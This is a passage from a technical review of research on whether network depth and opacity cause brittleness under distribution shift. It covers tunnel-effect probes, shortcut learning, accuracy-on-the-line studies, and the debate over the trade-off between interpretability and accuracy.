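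The number of classes mattered even more. Harun and colleagues kept the training set at 10,000 images and divided it into 10, 50 or 100 classes. The tunnel effect became much weaker as the number of classes grew. Increasing the number of images per class from 100 to 700 had little effect. A network must keep more kinds of detail to separate 100 classes than to separate ten, which may be why the variety of the data mattered more than the amount.

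Higher resolution also helped. In a 17-layer network, accuracy on new datasets began to fall at layer 9 when the training images were 32 pixels wide, and at layer 13 when they were 224 pixels wide. On average, though, resolution had only a small effect on r.

The original tunnel study used small images and mostly ten classes, so its conditions favoured a strong effect. When Harun and colleagues tested eight widely used networks trained on the full 1,000-class ImageNet dataset, six had no tunnel and two, both versions of ResNet-50, had weak ones. By contrast, of the 64 networks they trained themselves, 39 retained less than 80 percent of their best accuracy on average, and only four retained at least 95 percent.

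They therefore revised the hypothesis to say that the extractor grows with the diversity of the training data and, with enough diversity, takes up the whole network. Extra layers would then help represent the data rather than just lengthen the tunnel.

They also disputed how the original study located the tunnel. In the 17-layer network trained on small images, accuracy on familiar data reached 95 percent of its final value only at layer 14, five layers after accuracy on new data had started to fall. Accuracy on familiar data can therefore be a poor guide to where the harm begins.

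The two teams also disagree about how much late layers learn about a specific task. Masarczyk and colleagues trained a VGG network on five CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five. When they took the network from after the first task and gave it the late layers from after the second, its accuracy on the first task barely changed, from 92.0 to 92.5 percent. When Harun and colleagues ran a similar test on ImageNet-100 with a ResNet, accuracy fell from 64.0 to 37.6 percent. With more varied data, the late layers had evidently learned something specific to each task.

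### Compression without extra layers

If compression causes the harm, more compression should hurt accuracy on new data even when the number of layers stays the same. In the follow-up study, Masarczyk and colleagues tested this by rescaling the scores a network gives each class before softmax turns them into probabilities.

Dividing the scores by a number called the temperature makes the probabilities more even. For two classes with scores of 2 and 0, softmax gives probabilities of 88 and 12 percent. At a temperature of 10, the scores become 0.2 and 0, and the probabilities are 55 and 45 percent. To make confident predictions at a high temperature, the network has to learn to produce much larger scores.

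A deep network compresses its input partly by lining up its layers so that each one stretches the signal in the same few directions. The stretching multiplies across layers, so if every layer stretches one direction by a factor of 1.5, ten layers stretch it by a factor of about 58. Other directions grow much less, so a few come to dominate and the rest carry little information. Depth can therefore amplify compression, but the amount also depends on how the network is trained.

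When a ResNet-50 trained on the full ImageNet started with smaller scores, its output scores varied noticeably in 128 directions instead of 947. Its accuracy on other data dropped by 22 percent between the best layer and the last, instead of 5 percent. With ImageNet-100, the same architecture's drop rose from 5 to 50 percent.

These networks had the same layers, so depth cannot explain the difference. A large loss on new data can therefore appear without any increase in depth. The experiment doesn't quite prove that compression is the cause, because changing the scale of the scores alters the whole course of training.

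### New probes and unchanged models

The tunnel experiments do not directly measure brittleness. A network trained on CIFAR-10 can only output one of ten labels, such as "cat" or "truck", so it cannot correctly label a rose from CIFAR-100, however good its features are. The researchers therefore trained a new probe on labelled examples of the new classes.

This procedure measures transfer, meaning how useful a network's features are for a new task. Brittleness concerns a model used without retraining. When a hospital starts using a pneumonia classifier from another hospital, the scans change but the possible labels stay the same. A network could lose information about roses and still recognise pneumonia well on the new scans.

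The value of r also doesn't measure how much accuracy drops from familiar to shifted data. If a network is right 95 percent of the time on familiar images, and probes on all its later layers reach 40 percent on shifted ones, r is 100 percent and the network has no tunnel, even though it is very brittle.

In the original tunnel study, Masarczyk and colleagues tested networks trained on CIFAR-10 on several other datasets. Accuracy declined least on STL-10, whose images come from a different source but which shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10. Late layers may therefore lose more of the information needed to recognize new classes than of the information needed to recognize familiar classes in new photographs.

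Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, came closer to measuring brittleness. They trained probes only on familiar data and tested them on shifted data with the same labels. One test used Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the background usually matches the type of bird. On the group the model handled worst, such as waterbirds on land, a probe on the last layer before the output was 79.4 percent accurate, compared with 87.1 percent for the best earlier layer. On CelebA, a set of face photographs, the corresponding accuracies were 56.0 and 82.0 percent.

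On CIFAR-10 images with added noise and other corruptions, the best earlier layer beat the last by two to five percentage points. On two collections of unusual ImageNet pictures, the gain was less than one point. So training probes on the new data doesn't fully explain the advantage of earlier layers, though the size of that advantage depends heavily on the kind of shift.

To explain this result, Uselis and Oh measured how far shifted images moved from the training images at each layer. They divided the average squared distance between training and test images of the same group by the average among the training images. If those averages are 15 and 10, the ratio is 1.5, so the test images lie farther from the training images than the training images typically lie from each other. For groups that were rare in training, the ratio was highest at the last layer. A classifier that has learned where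 the training images lie is then more likely to misclassify the test images.

Their method still needs some shifted data, because they used labelled shifted examples to choose the best layer. They also compared layers within one trained network. Cutting a network off at layer 7 is different from training a seven-layer network, which might learn to compress its activations in its own last layers.

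### Noise, blur and harder pictures

Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) extended these comparisons to large vision transformers in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, which covers 15 models with 22 million to 7 billion parameters. In one experiment, they trained probes on clean CIFAR-10 images and tested them on images with noise, blur, snow or altered contrast. As the corruption became more severe, the best place for a probe moved to earlier layers, and its advantage over the usual place at the end of the network grew.

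Model size had no significant effect on this advantage across the wider set of 18 datasets. Larger models usually have more layers, so this is weak evidence against a general penalty for depth. The advantage was smaller for models trained on more data, as Harun and colleagues' revised hypothesis predicts. But the models also differed in architecture and training method, and Odonnat and colleagues stress that their findings do not establish causes. The final layer was still the best more often than any other layer, although the best probe usually read a signal inside that layer rather than its output.

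A related experiment suggests that late layers are specialised rather than inherently fragile. In *Layer by layer, module by module*, Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026) probed a vision transformer with 86 million parameters on 11 datasets. Without further training, the final layers did worse than the middle layers on the datasets they considered most shifted. After they trained the whole model on a dataset, the final layers performed best on that dataset.

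The same layers can therefore help or hurt, depending on whether the new data resemble the data the model was last trained on. The researchers had no direct measure of how much each dataset differed from the original training data, so they ranked the datasets by the accuracy the model reached after further training. That accuracy may also reflect how hard the images are to classify.

All these studies compare places inside a network. Fewer studies vary the depth of the whole network while keeping the data fixed. *Robustness in deep learning: the good (width), the bad (depth), and the ugly (initialization)* (2022) covers small changes to the input. It reports that robustness improved with width and that depth had a larger effect in convolutional networks than in fully connected ones. Small changes to an input are a narrower test than data from a new source, so this result applies to only part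 of the question.

### Depth and the preference for shortcuts

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) ran a more controlled experiment in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* to test whether deeper networks rely more on shortcuts. They created artificial data with two cues to the correct answer. The core cue was right 90 percent of the time and the shortcut 85 percent, but the shortcut was 64 times as strong in the input. An ideal classifier would weigh the cues by their reliability and ignore their strength.

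The researchers trained fully connected networks of various depths and widths on the same kind of data, then tested them on inputs covering every combination of the two cues, including those where the cues disagreed. They measured how much more each network relied on the shortcut than the ideal classifier did, and found that this bias increased with depth.

Linear models had relatively little bias, but adding a single hidden layer of ReLU units was enough to produce it. Hermann and colleagues supported this with an approximate mathematical analysis of very wide networks with one hidden layer. In their analysis, each cue has a strength a and average values of μ and −μ for the two classes, and the network is more sensitive to the cue with the larger product aμ.

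In the experiment, an accuracy of 90 percent corresponds to a μ of about 1.28, and 85 percent to about 1.04. The core cue's product is therefore 1 × 1.28 = 1.28, while the shortcut's is 64 × 1.04, or about 66. Because the shortcut's product is much larger, the network favors it even though it is less reliable. According to the same analysis, a linear network does not favor the stronger cue.

This is the best evidence here that adding layers can itself encourage the kind of learning that fails on shifted data. But the analysis covers only one hidden layer, so it doesn't explain why the bias kept growing with depth. Deeper networks also had more parameters at a given width, and the data were artificial, with one cue made far stronger than the other.

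Hermann and colleagues found similar behaviour in photographs. When they trained ResNet-18 to recognise birds, it relied on the background more than an ideal classifier would. Making the background smaller or removing its colour improved accuracy on birds in unusual surroundings. But they ran this test only on ResNet-18, so it doesn't show the effect of depth.

### Language models that benefit from depth

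The language models of Petty and colleagues provide the strongest evidence in the other direction. Within each of the three families, the researchers varied depth but kept the number of parameters fixed. They first trained every model on about 131 billion tokens of web text and measured its perplexity. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones.

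Deeper models generally had lower perplexity, but most of the improvement came from the first layers added. In the largest family, the one-layer model had 1.99 times the perplexity of the best model, which had 24 layers. The ratio was 1.86 in the middle family, where 12 layers were best, and 1.59 in the smallest, where five were best.

Petty and colleagues then trained the models further on four tasks that test compositional generalisation, the ability to combine familiar parts in new ways. In one task, COGS, a model translates a sentence such as "A hedgehog ate the cake" into a formal description of who did what. The word "hedgehog" might appear only as a subject in the training sentences and then as an object in the test. An answer counted as correct only if the whole description was right.

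Another task was to turn active sentences into passive ones. Given "our vultures admired her walrus above some zebra", the model should produce "her walrus above some zebra was admired by our vultures". A model that relies on the positions of nouns might move the wrong one, so the task tests for that shortcut.

Deeper models usually did better on the new combinations, but accuracy levelled off at four to six layers on COGS, and at two to four layers on a simplified version of COGS and on a set of questions about US geography. These thresholds were about the same in all three families. The pattern was less regular on the passive sentences, although the deepest models still did better than the shallowest.

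Better performance on familiar data does not fully explain this advantage. When Petty and colleagues compared models on COGS at points of equal loss on familiar examples, the deeper ones were still more accurate on new combinations. Depth also helped, up to six layers, when they started task-specific training from points where the models had equal perplexity on web text. Both comparisons used one training run per model, so chance may explain some of the differences.

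Adding layers helped mostly with familiar words in new roles, but the models still did not learn the general rule for building sentences. Even the deepest models in the largest family failed systematically on test sentences with new structures, such as clauses nested more deeply than any in training.

The combinations may also not have been entirely new to the models. A model that never saw "hedgehog" as an object in the COGS training data may well have seen it as one in the web text. Petty and colleagues acknowledge this. Such exposure could raise every model's score, and the deeper models might have learned more from it.

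These results do not contradict the tunnel experiments. The language models learned from varied text, had residual connections and were tested after all their layers had adapted to the task. Most of the classifiers with strong tunnels learned from small images, and the researchers left the classifiers unchanged while training new probes. Any of these differences could explain why extra layers helped the language models and hurt the classifiers.

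### Whether opacity plays a part

In the tunnel experiments, the layers that hurt accuracy on new data make the activations simpler. By the end of the VGG network, the activations vary in about ten main directions, one for each class. A person could summarise such a layer as recording the class of the image and little else. Features from earlier layers transfer better, and those layers hold more varied information and would take longer to describe. If complexity made a network fail on new data, features from the earlier layers should transfer worse.

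Simple activations don't necessarily make a network's computation explainable, because the layers that produce them may still be hard to follow. None of these researchers asked people to explain the networks. Zimmermann and colleagues found that for most image models, a layer's position made little difference to how well people predicted its units' responses.

A stronger argument comes from an experiment on AlexNet in which Zhou and colleagues randomly mixed a layer's units, removing most of the recognisable concepts. If the next layer undoes the mixing exactly, the network gives the same output as before for every image, familiar or shifted. Its units are much harder to interpret, but the network is no more or less brittle. So a lack of explainability does not by itself make a network fail, at least when explainability means having interpretable units.

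Opacity and brittleness could still occur together because they have a common cause. Barceló and colleagues proved that a single hidden layer is enough to make some questions about a decision hard to answer, and Hermann and colleagues observed that it is also enough to produce the shortcut bias. Someone who compared linear models with neural networks on such data might find that the less explainable models relied more on shortcuts. But explaining one of those networks would not change which cue it had learned. Hermann and colleagues could map a network's answer for every combination of the two cues in their artificial data, and the network was still biased.

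An explanation can help people repair a model. Probes showed that earlier layers of the CelebA classifier held information that its last layer used poorly, and classifying from an earlier layer instead raised accuracy on the worst group by 26 points. This fits the weaker reading of the argument, that understanding a network makes its failures easier to find and fix.

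## What comparisons of many trained networks show about shifted data

In the experiments on shifted data described so far, researchers trained a limited number of networks and changed one or two things about them. Researchers have also taken hundreds of existing networks and plotted each one's accuracy on shifted data against its accuracy on familiar data. Networks that are more accurate on familiar data are usually more accurate on shifted data too. Deeper networks mostly follow the same trend, whereas they should fall below it if depth itself made networks brittle. Knowing how many layers a network has therefore adds little to a prediction of its accuracy on shifted data.

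### Rebuilding two standard test sets

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They followed the original procedures as closely as they could, including the sources of the photographs and the instructions for the people who checked them. They then tested 34 CIFAR-10 models and 67 ImageNet models, ranging from methods older than deep learning to the best networks of 2018.

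Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and, for most models, by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. Yet the ranking of the models hardly changed, and two straight lines described the results well:

CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

An ImageNet model with 70 percent accuracy on the original images should therefore score about 57.5 percent on the new ones, and a model with 80 percent should score about 68.6 percent. More accurate models lose fewer percentage points on the new images because both slopes are greater than 1.

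The slopes mean that the newest models gained more accuracy on the new images than on the old ones. This is evidence against the idea that years of tuning had fitted the models to the old test images, because the newest models would then have gained little on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder for the models. When they rebuilt the ImageNet set from the photographs that crowdworkers had most often matched to the right class, average accuracy was 2 points above the original level, rather than 12 points below it. People seem less sensitive to such differences. Nine graduate students labelled the hardest CIFAR-10 images from both sets and on average did 0.8 points better on the new ones.

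### Distance from the trend line

A network may do better on shifted data simply because it is better in general. To separate the two, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, defined effective robustness as

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)).

Here acc₁ and acc₂ are the accuracies of model f on familiar and shifted data, and β is the trend line for ordinary models. Effective robustness is how far the model's accuracy on shifted data is above that line.

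Suppose model A scores 80 percent on familiar data and 75 percent on shifted data, while model B scores 90 percent on familiar data and 76 percent on shifted data. Model B is slightly more accurate on the shifted data. But the ImageNet line above predicts 68.6 percent for A and 79.7 percent for B, so A's effective robustness is +6.4 points and B's is −3.7.

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. They found that changing the architecture raised accuracy on shifted data by about as much as expected from the gain on familiar data. Most methods designed to make networks robust also failed to raise accuracy on shifted natural photographs beyond the level expected from accuracy on familiar data.

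Effective robustness alone doesn't make a model useful, because a method can raise it while lowering accuracy everywhere. In a test on neighbouring video frames, networks trained to resist adversarial attacks averaged 6.7 points above the trend, but the ResNet-50 versions were on average 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than an ordinary ResNet-50.

### Why so many models fall on one line

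Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, extended the comparison to more than 3,000 models and several new kinds of data. They plotted accuracies on a probit scale, which converts each accuracy into a position on a bell curve, so 50 percent becomes 0, 84 percent about 1 and 97.7 percent about 2. They used R² to measure how closely the points followed a straight line, with 1 meaning that every model lies exactly on the line and 0 meaning that the line has no predictive value. R² was above 0.98 for rebuilt CIFAR-10 images, for CIFAR-10 images with added fog, and for satellite photographs taken years after those used for training.

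They also offered a simple mathematical account. In it, the images of one class scatter around a centre μ and those of the other around −μ, with spread σ in every direction. On the probit scale, a linear classifier's accuracy then equals m/σ, where m is the distance from each centre to the boundary between the classes.

If a shift multiplies the distance between the centres by α and the spread by γ, every classifier's probit accuracy is multiplied by α/γ, so all the classifiers fall on one line. For example, if α is 0.7 and γ is 1, a classifier with 90 percent accuracy moves from 1.28 to 0.90 on the probit scale, which is about 82 percent. One with 97.7 percent accuracy moves from 2 to 1.4, or about 92 percent. The second classifier is still more accurate after the shift, and its accuracy falls by fewer percentage points.

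The shift may also move the centres in a random direction, but when there are many inputs, this almost certainly has little effect on any particular classifier. The proof covers only linear classifiers, but in simulations nearest-neighbour classifiers, which copy the label of the most similar training example, followed the same line.

Under this account, the line should break down when, for example, a shift adds equal noise in every direction to data whose natural spread is unequal. Miller and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10. R² was only 0.44 with equal noise, but rose to 0.93 when they gave the noise the same pattern of spread as the images.

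### Networks of increasing depth

If deeper networks are more accurate on familiar data, the trend predicts that they will also be more accurate on shifted data, though still less accurate than on familiar data. Recht and colleagues' ImageNet results include five residual networks of increasing depth. The last column gives each network's distance from the researchers' trend line, calculated from the rounded formula above.

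| Layers | Original images | New images | Drop (points) | Distance from trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 69.8% | 57.2% | 12.6 | −0.1 |
| 34 | 73.3% | 61.2% | 12.1 | 0.0 |
| 50 | 76.1% | 63.3% | 12.8 | −1.0 |
| 101 | 77.4% | 65.7% | 11.7 | 0.0 |
| 152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 | +0.3 |

From 18 to 152 layers, accuracy rose by 8.5 points on the original images and by 9.8 on the new ones. Each accuracy on the new images is uncertain by about a point, so chance could explain all five networks' distances from the trend line. These five are a small part of the 67 networks used to fit the line.

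The CIFAR-10 results cover a greater range of depth. The accuracy of a model with a single convolutional layer, whose 256,000 filters came from random patches of images, fell from 84.2 to 69.9 percent. The accuracy of a 110-layer residual network fell from 93.5 to 85.2 percent. The shallow model lost 6 points more, but both are within half a point of the trend line. Four residual networks of the same basic design, with 32, 44, 56 and 110 layers, lost between 7.7 and 8.8 points, with no clear pattern by depth. A 110-layer network of a modified design lost 6.9 points.

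Miller and colleagues varied the depth of residual networks from 18 to 101 layers, along with several training settings, and the networks stayed on the same line. Logistic regression, which has no hidden layers, also fell on that line. If hidden layers by themselves made models brittle, logistic regression should lie above it.

None of these comparisons isolates depth. The deeper residual networks also have more parameters, and Miller and colleagues changed depth and training settings together. The comparisons also did not measure explainability.

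These results seem to conflict with the tunnel effect, in which extra layers made features less useful on new data. But the tunnel-effect experiments mostly used new probes trained to recognise new classes, while the networks compared here kept their original outputs and classes.

### Corrupted photographs

In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) created ImageNet-C by applying 15 kinds of damage to ImageNet test photographs, including blur, snow and digital compression, each at five strengths. For each kind, they divided a network's total error across the five strengths by AlexNet's, then averaged the 15 results as percentages. AlexNet therefore scores 100, and lower scores are better.

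| Network | Error on clean images | Corruption score |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100.0 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0% | 93.5 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9 |
| VGG-19 with batch normalisation | 25.8% | 81.6 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 84.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 |

Within each family, the deeper network did better on both clean and damaged images. Other design choices mattered at least as much. Adding batch normalisation to VGG-19 improved its score on damaged images by 7.3 points, while going from 11 layers to 19 improved it by 4.6. ResNet-18 also did better than VGG-19 on damaged images, although it made more errors on clean ones.

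The result changes if brittleness means the size of the drop in accuracy. Hendrycks and Dietterich also measured how far each network's error rose from clean to damaged images, relative to AlexNet's rise. By this measure, robustness changed little between AlexNet and the ResNets, and if anything got worse. Suppose AlexNet mislabels 80 percent of the damaged images and ResNet-50 mislabels 61 percent. ResNet-50 is much more accurate on these images, but its error has risen by 37.1 points, slightly more than AlexNet's 36.5.

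A network's resistance to artificial image corruption is also a poor predictor of how well it handles natural shifts. Taori and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.24 between resistance to corruption and effective robustness on the rebuilt ImageNet images.

Networks that cope with one level of image damage can become much less accurate when the same damage gets slightly worse. In *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2023) trained networks on handwritten digits with little or no noise and tested them at ten increasing noise levels. They then selected the networks that did best at level 4. With ordinary training, four-layer networks averaged 78 percent accuracy at that level but only 48 percent at level 5, while ResNet-50 networks fell from 97 to 84 percent. With VREx, a training method meant to help models generalise to new conditions, the four-layer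 networks did better at level 4, reaching 90 percent compared with 65 percent for the ResNet-50 networks. The advantage of the larger, deeper network therefore depended on how the researchers trained it.

### Training data and departures from the trend

Training data explain departures from the trend line better than architecture does. Among the more accurate networks that Taori and colleagues tested, most of those clearly above the line had trained on much larger and more varied datasets than standard ImageNet. On the rebuilt ImageNet images, a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 classes was 2.1 points above the line, and several networks trained on a billion Instagram pictures were about 1.5 points above. Quantity alone was not enough, since a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images was 0.2 points below the line.

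When Taori and colleagues trained networks on fewer ImageNet images or fewer classes, the networks became less accurate but stayed on the line. However, Harun and colleagues found that the number of classes strongly affected the tunnel effect. Variety within ImageNet may help a network's features transfer to new classes without making it more robust on the classes it was trained on.

The CLIP models, which learned from 400 million captioned images, depart further from the trend. Miller and colleagues found two of them well above the line on several natural shifts from ImageNet when the models were used without training on ImageNet. Li and colleagues report that later research attributed this mainly to the diversity of CLIP's training data. The mathematical account allows for such an advantage because varied data may contain information about the shift.

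Further training on a narrow task can remove the advantage. Networks trained on ImageNet and then on CIFAR-10 or satellite images were more accurate than networks trained only on the later dataset, but they lay on the same line. But networks first trained on ImageNet followed a different line on wildlife photographs from new cameras. Miller and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's varied viewpoints may have prepared them for new camera angles.

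Large pretrained models can still be brittle where their earlier training is little help. Li and colleagues adapted CLIP models to new tasks, and some became almost perfectly accurate on them. A very mild shift of a kind rare in CLIP's original data could then reduce these models' accuracy disproportionately more than that of models trained from scratch.

More recent work has not solved the problem. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, note that no specialised training method has performed significantly better on shifted data than ordinary training. Khaitan and Banerjee (2026), in *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, still describe brittleness as a significant barrier to using deep networks in practice.

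### Models that tie on the standard test

Accuracy on familiar data sometimes predicts accuracy on shifted data poorly. Miller and colleagues trained models to detect tumours in tissue images from three hospitals and tested them on images from another. Among models with 95 percent accuracy on familiar images, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50 percent, which is no better than guessing, to 95 percent. The R² between the two accuracies was 0.40, and it remained at 0.39 when they averaged ten training runs of each model, so random variation between runs doesn't explain the spread.

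Researchers call this problem underspecification. Several solutions do equally well on the training data and the standard test, so these don't determine which solution a model learns or how it will behave on other data. The bracket-classifying models described at the start are a small example, since counting brackets and checking their nesting gave the same answers on the training data.

The relationship can even reverse, so that the model with the higher accuracy on familiar data is the worse choice for new data. Suppose a hospital's metal token identifies pneumonia correctly in 90 percent of familiar scans, and the appearance of the lungs does so in 85 percent. A model that uses the token will score higher on the standard test than one that uses the lungs. If the token is uninformative at a new hospital, the first model will be right only half the time there, while the second may still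 reach 85 percent.

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy training data combined with nuisance features, which are inputs irrelevant to the right answer, can be enough to make accuracy on shifted data fall as accuracy on familiar data rises. They also proved that a linear model's error on shifted data must stay above some minimum when the noise and nuisance features meet certain conditions, so this kind of failure doesn't require depth.

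Where models follow the trend, people can choose the better one from its accuracy on familiar data, without knowing how it works. The tumour detectors tie on that measure, so it cannot separate a model that will fail from one that won't. A faithful explanation might separate them, for example by revealing that one model relies on the colour of the tissue stain, which differs between hospitals. This supports only the weaker reading of the argument about opacity, that understanding a model helps people see a failure coming.

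Researchers can also address such a failure without explaining the network. Miller and colleagues randomly altered the colours of the training images to imitate differences between hospitals, which considerably raised average accuracy at the new hospital and increased R² to 0.77. This method was based on knowledge of how hospitals prepare tissue.

### Predicting failures from outputs alone

People can sometimes predict accuracy on shifted data without explanations or correct labels. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, measured how often pairs of networks gave the same answer. Wherever accuracy on familiar and shifted data followed a line, agreement between networks followed almost the same line. Measuring agreement requires only unlabelled images, so they could use it to estimate accuracy on shifted data, with an average error of at most two percentage points on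 those datasets. For the tumour images, neither accuracy nor agreement followed a clear line, so people could tell from the agreement alone not to trust the estimate.

Yu and colleagues tested this method and nine others on 29 shifted datasets, using 1,444 trained models. The methods generally worked well for artificial corruptions but poorly for natural shifts, so a model's outputs are often not enough to predict how it will perform under realistic conditions.

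Khaitan and Banerjee recorded which connections inside a network carried unusually large signals for each class, then calculated how much these patterns differed between classes. In Inception-v3, an image classifier, the average difference was 0.365 on ordinary ImageNet photographs and 0.064 on artistic renderings of ImageNet classes. The measure also distinguished trained networks from untrained ones, and from one that had memorised random labels. Distinguishing between the tumour detectors is harder, because they have all learned the task and score the same on familiar images.

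## How interpretable models compare with deep networks

Most of the evidence so far compares neural networks with one another. Comparing deep networks with interpretable models, such as short rule lists or linear models with few inputs, tests the popular argument more directly. If greater accuracy requires less explainability, the interpretable models should do worse on data similar to their training data. If a lack of explainability makes models brittle, the interpretable models should lose less accuracy on data that differs from their training data. Researchers have tested the first prediction many times but have rarely tested the second.

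### The DARPA chart

The best-known chart of the trade-off appeared in DARPA's August 2016 call for proposals to a research programme called Explainable Artificial Intelligence. The chart arranged types of machine learning by accuracy and explainability. Deep learning was the most accurate and least explainable, and decision trees were the least accurate and most explainable.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) points out that the chart was not based on data and that its axes had no units. She also asks whether comparing a 1984 decision-tree method with a 2018 deep network would be a fair way to judge interpretable models.

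Similar charts still appear in surveys. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Mumuni and Mumuni (2025) put rule sets, decision trees and linear models at the interpretable end and deep networks at the accurate end. They add that their chart assumes complex problems, and that simple models are competitive on simpler problems.

### Rudin's argument against the trade-off

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. She argues that deep networks and large collections of decision trees often do no better than logistic regression or a short rule list when the inputs are well prepared and already have a clear meaning, such as a person's age or number of past arrests.

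She also argues that interpretable models help people prepare the data. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the records included free-text repair tickets and accounts of cables dating back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1 percent. Reading the models' results helped the team correct errors in the data and abandon false assumptions, which improved accuracy much more than changing the algorithm did. The most accurate models were sparse ones that the team had refined in this way.

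Rudin explains why accurate interpretable models might exist in many fields using the Rashomon set, which is the set of all models whose accuracy is within a small margin of the best. Many different models may do almost equally well, because limited data is often not enough to identify a single best one. If the set is large and its models make varied predictions, some of them are probably close to simple functions. A simple function that closely matches an accurate model is also accurate, so the set probably contains an interpretable model.

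It is a conjecture that a large Rashomon set (the models that predict almost as well as the best one) contains a simple model. Suppose the right answer depends on whether an odd number of 20 features are present, and every combination of features is equally common. A rule list that checks only 19 of the features is right half the time, so no short list belongs to the Rashomon set, even if many complicated models do.

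The argument also applies only to data that resembles the training data. An interpretable model that matches the most accurate models on such data could still fail on shifted data, as some of the tumour detectors did.

Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but three rules produced by an algorithm called CORELS were about as accurate on data from Broward County, Florida. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three.

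CORELS searches for the rule list with the lowest value of

error rate + λ × number of rules,

where λ is the amount of accuracy one would give up to remove a rule. If λ is 0.01, a list of three rules with 33 percent error scores 0.33 + 0.03 = 0.36, and a list of eight rules with 30 percent error scores 0.30 + 0.08 = 0.38. CORELS would choose the shorter list. Finding the best list can be very hard in general, but it took less than a minute for the Florida data.

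This example provides little evidence about depth, because COMPAS is not a neural network. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin believes it would be interpretable if its owner published it. Her example from credit scoring is more relevant. In a 2018 competition, FICO asked entrants to build an opaque model and then explain it. Interpretable entries predicted defaults just as well, and one won a prize.

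Rudin also rejects the compromise of using an opaque model with a post-hoc explanation. An explanation that matches the model 90 percent of the time is wrong for one decision in ten, and people may not know which one. An explanation that matched the model's computation perfectly would make the model unnecessary.

### The case for a trade-off

The simplest argument for a trade-off is that interpretable models are a subset of all models, so the best interpretable model can be at most as accurate as the best model of any kind. Rudin argues that any gap in accuracy is often negligible, but does not claim that a gap can never exist.

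Mumuni and Mumuni argue that the gap grows as tasks become more complex, because deep networks can extract information from inputs with thousands of dimensions. They also note that building explainability into a network can impose constraints that reduce its accuracy. These constraints may instead require more computation, as they did with the weight-sparse language models.

*How transparency changed over time*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, raises another objection. Slightly improving a measure of interpretability without losing accuracy doesn't show that a model can become understandable without losing accuracy, because that may take a much larger improvement. The essay also describes a more encouraging result from genomics, in which researchers searched for networks that were accurate and whose weights resembled what experts already knew. Within a wide range of settings, the networks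 became much more interpretable and stayed accurate.

### When a restriction helps or hurts

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020) explain in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* how both sides can be right. They start with a set of models that a learning algorithm can choose from, and suppose that someone has judged which are interpretable, without defining interpretability themselves. For example, the full set might contain networks of various depths, and the interpretable set only those with no hidden layer. Whether it chooses from the full set or the interpretable set, the algorithm picks the model that makes the fewest errors on the training data.

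The chosen model's error rate on unseen examples from the same source has two parts. Approximation error is the error rate of the best model the algorithm could have chosen. Estimation error is the additional error that arises when limited data leads it to choose a worse one.

Restricting the set of models can never reduce approximation error, and may increase it by removing the best model. But it often reduces estimation error, because fewer of the remaining models can fit the training data by chance. Accuracy falls if approximation error rises by more than estimation error drops, and improves if it rises by less.

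The amount of training data often determines which effect is larger. With m training examples, estimation error is at most roughly proportional to √(d/m), so quadrupling the data halves this limit. Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that models in the set can label in every possible way. For straight lines that divide points on a plane, d is 3.

Suppose the best model of any kind has an error rate of 5 percent, and the best interpretable model has an error rate of 9 percent. Suppose also that estimation error halves each time the amount of data quadruples, and is three times as large when choosing from all models as when choosing from only the interpretable ones.

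| Training examples | Error with any model | Error with interpretable models only | Effect of the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 + 12 = 17% | 9 + 4 = 13% | Accuracy rises by 4 points |
| 4,000 | 5 + 6 = 11% | 9 + 2 = 11% | No change |
| 16,000 | 5 + 3 = 8% | 9 + 1 = 10% | Accuracy falls by 2 points |

The restriction also makes little difference if data are plentiful and the best interpretable model is about as good as the best of any kind. Rudin expects this situation when the Rashomon set is large.

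The formula gives only an upper limit, and a particular network may do much better. If the full set contains a nearly perfect model, estimation error can shrink in proportion to 1/m, much faster than 1/√m. The restriction may then offer no benefit even when data are fairly scarce.

This analysis doesn't depend on whether anyone can understand the model. Restricting the choice to an equally limited set of unreadable models could reduce estimation error just as much. If an interpretable model does better than a deep network, it may therefore be because the model is simple, not because it is transparent. The analysis also assumes that the training data and the new examples come from the same source, so it doesn't cover shifted data.

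Requiring a readable model can slow learning even when it does not change what the model computes. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of rules with three alternatives, such as "approve the loan if A and B are true, or C and D, or E and F". No fast method can always find an accurate rule of this form, unless a widely held belief in computer science is false.

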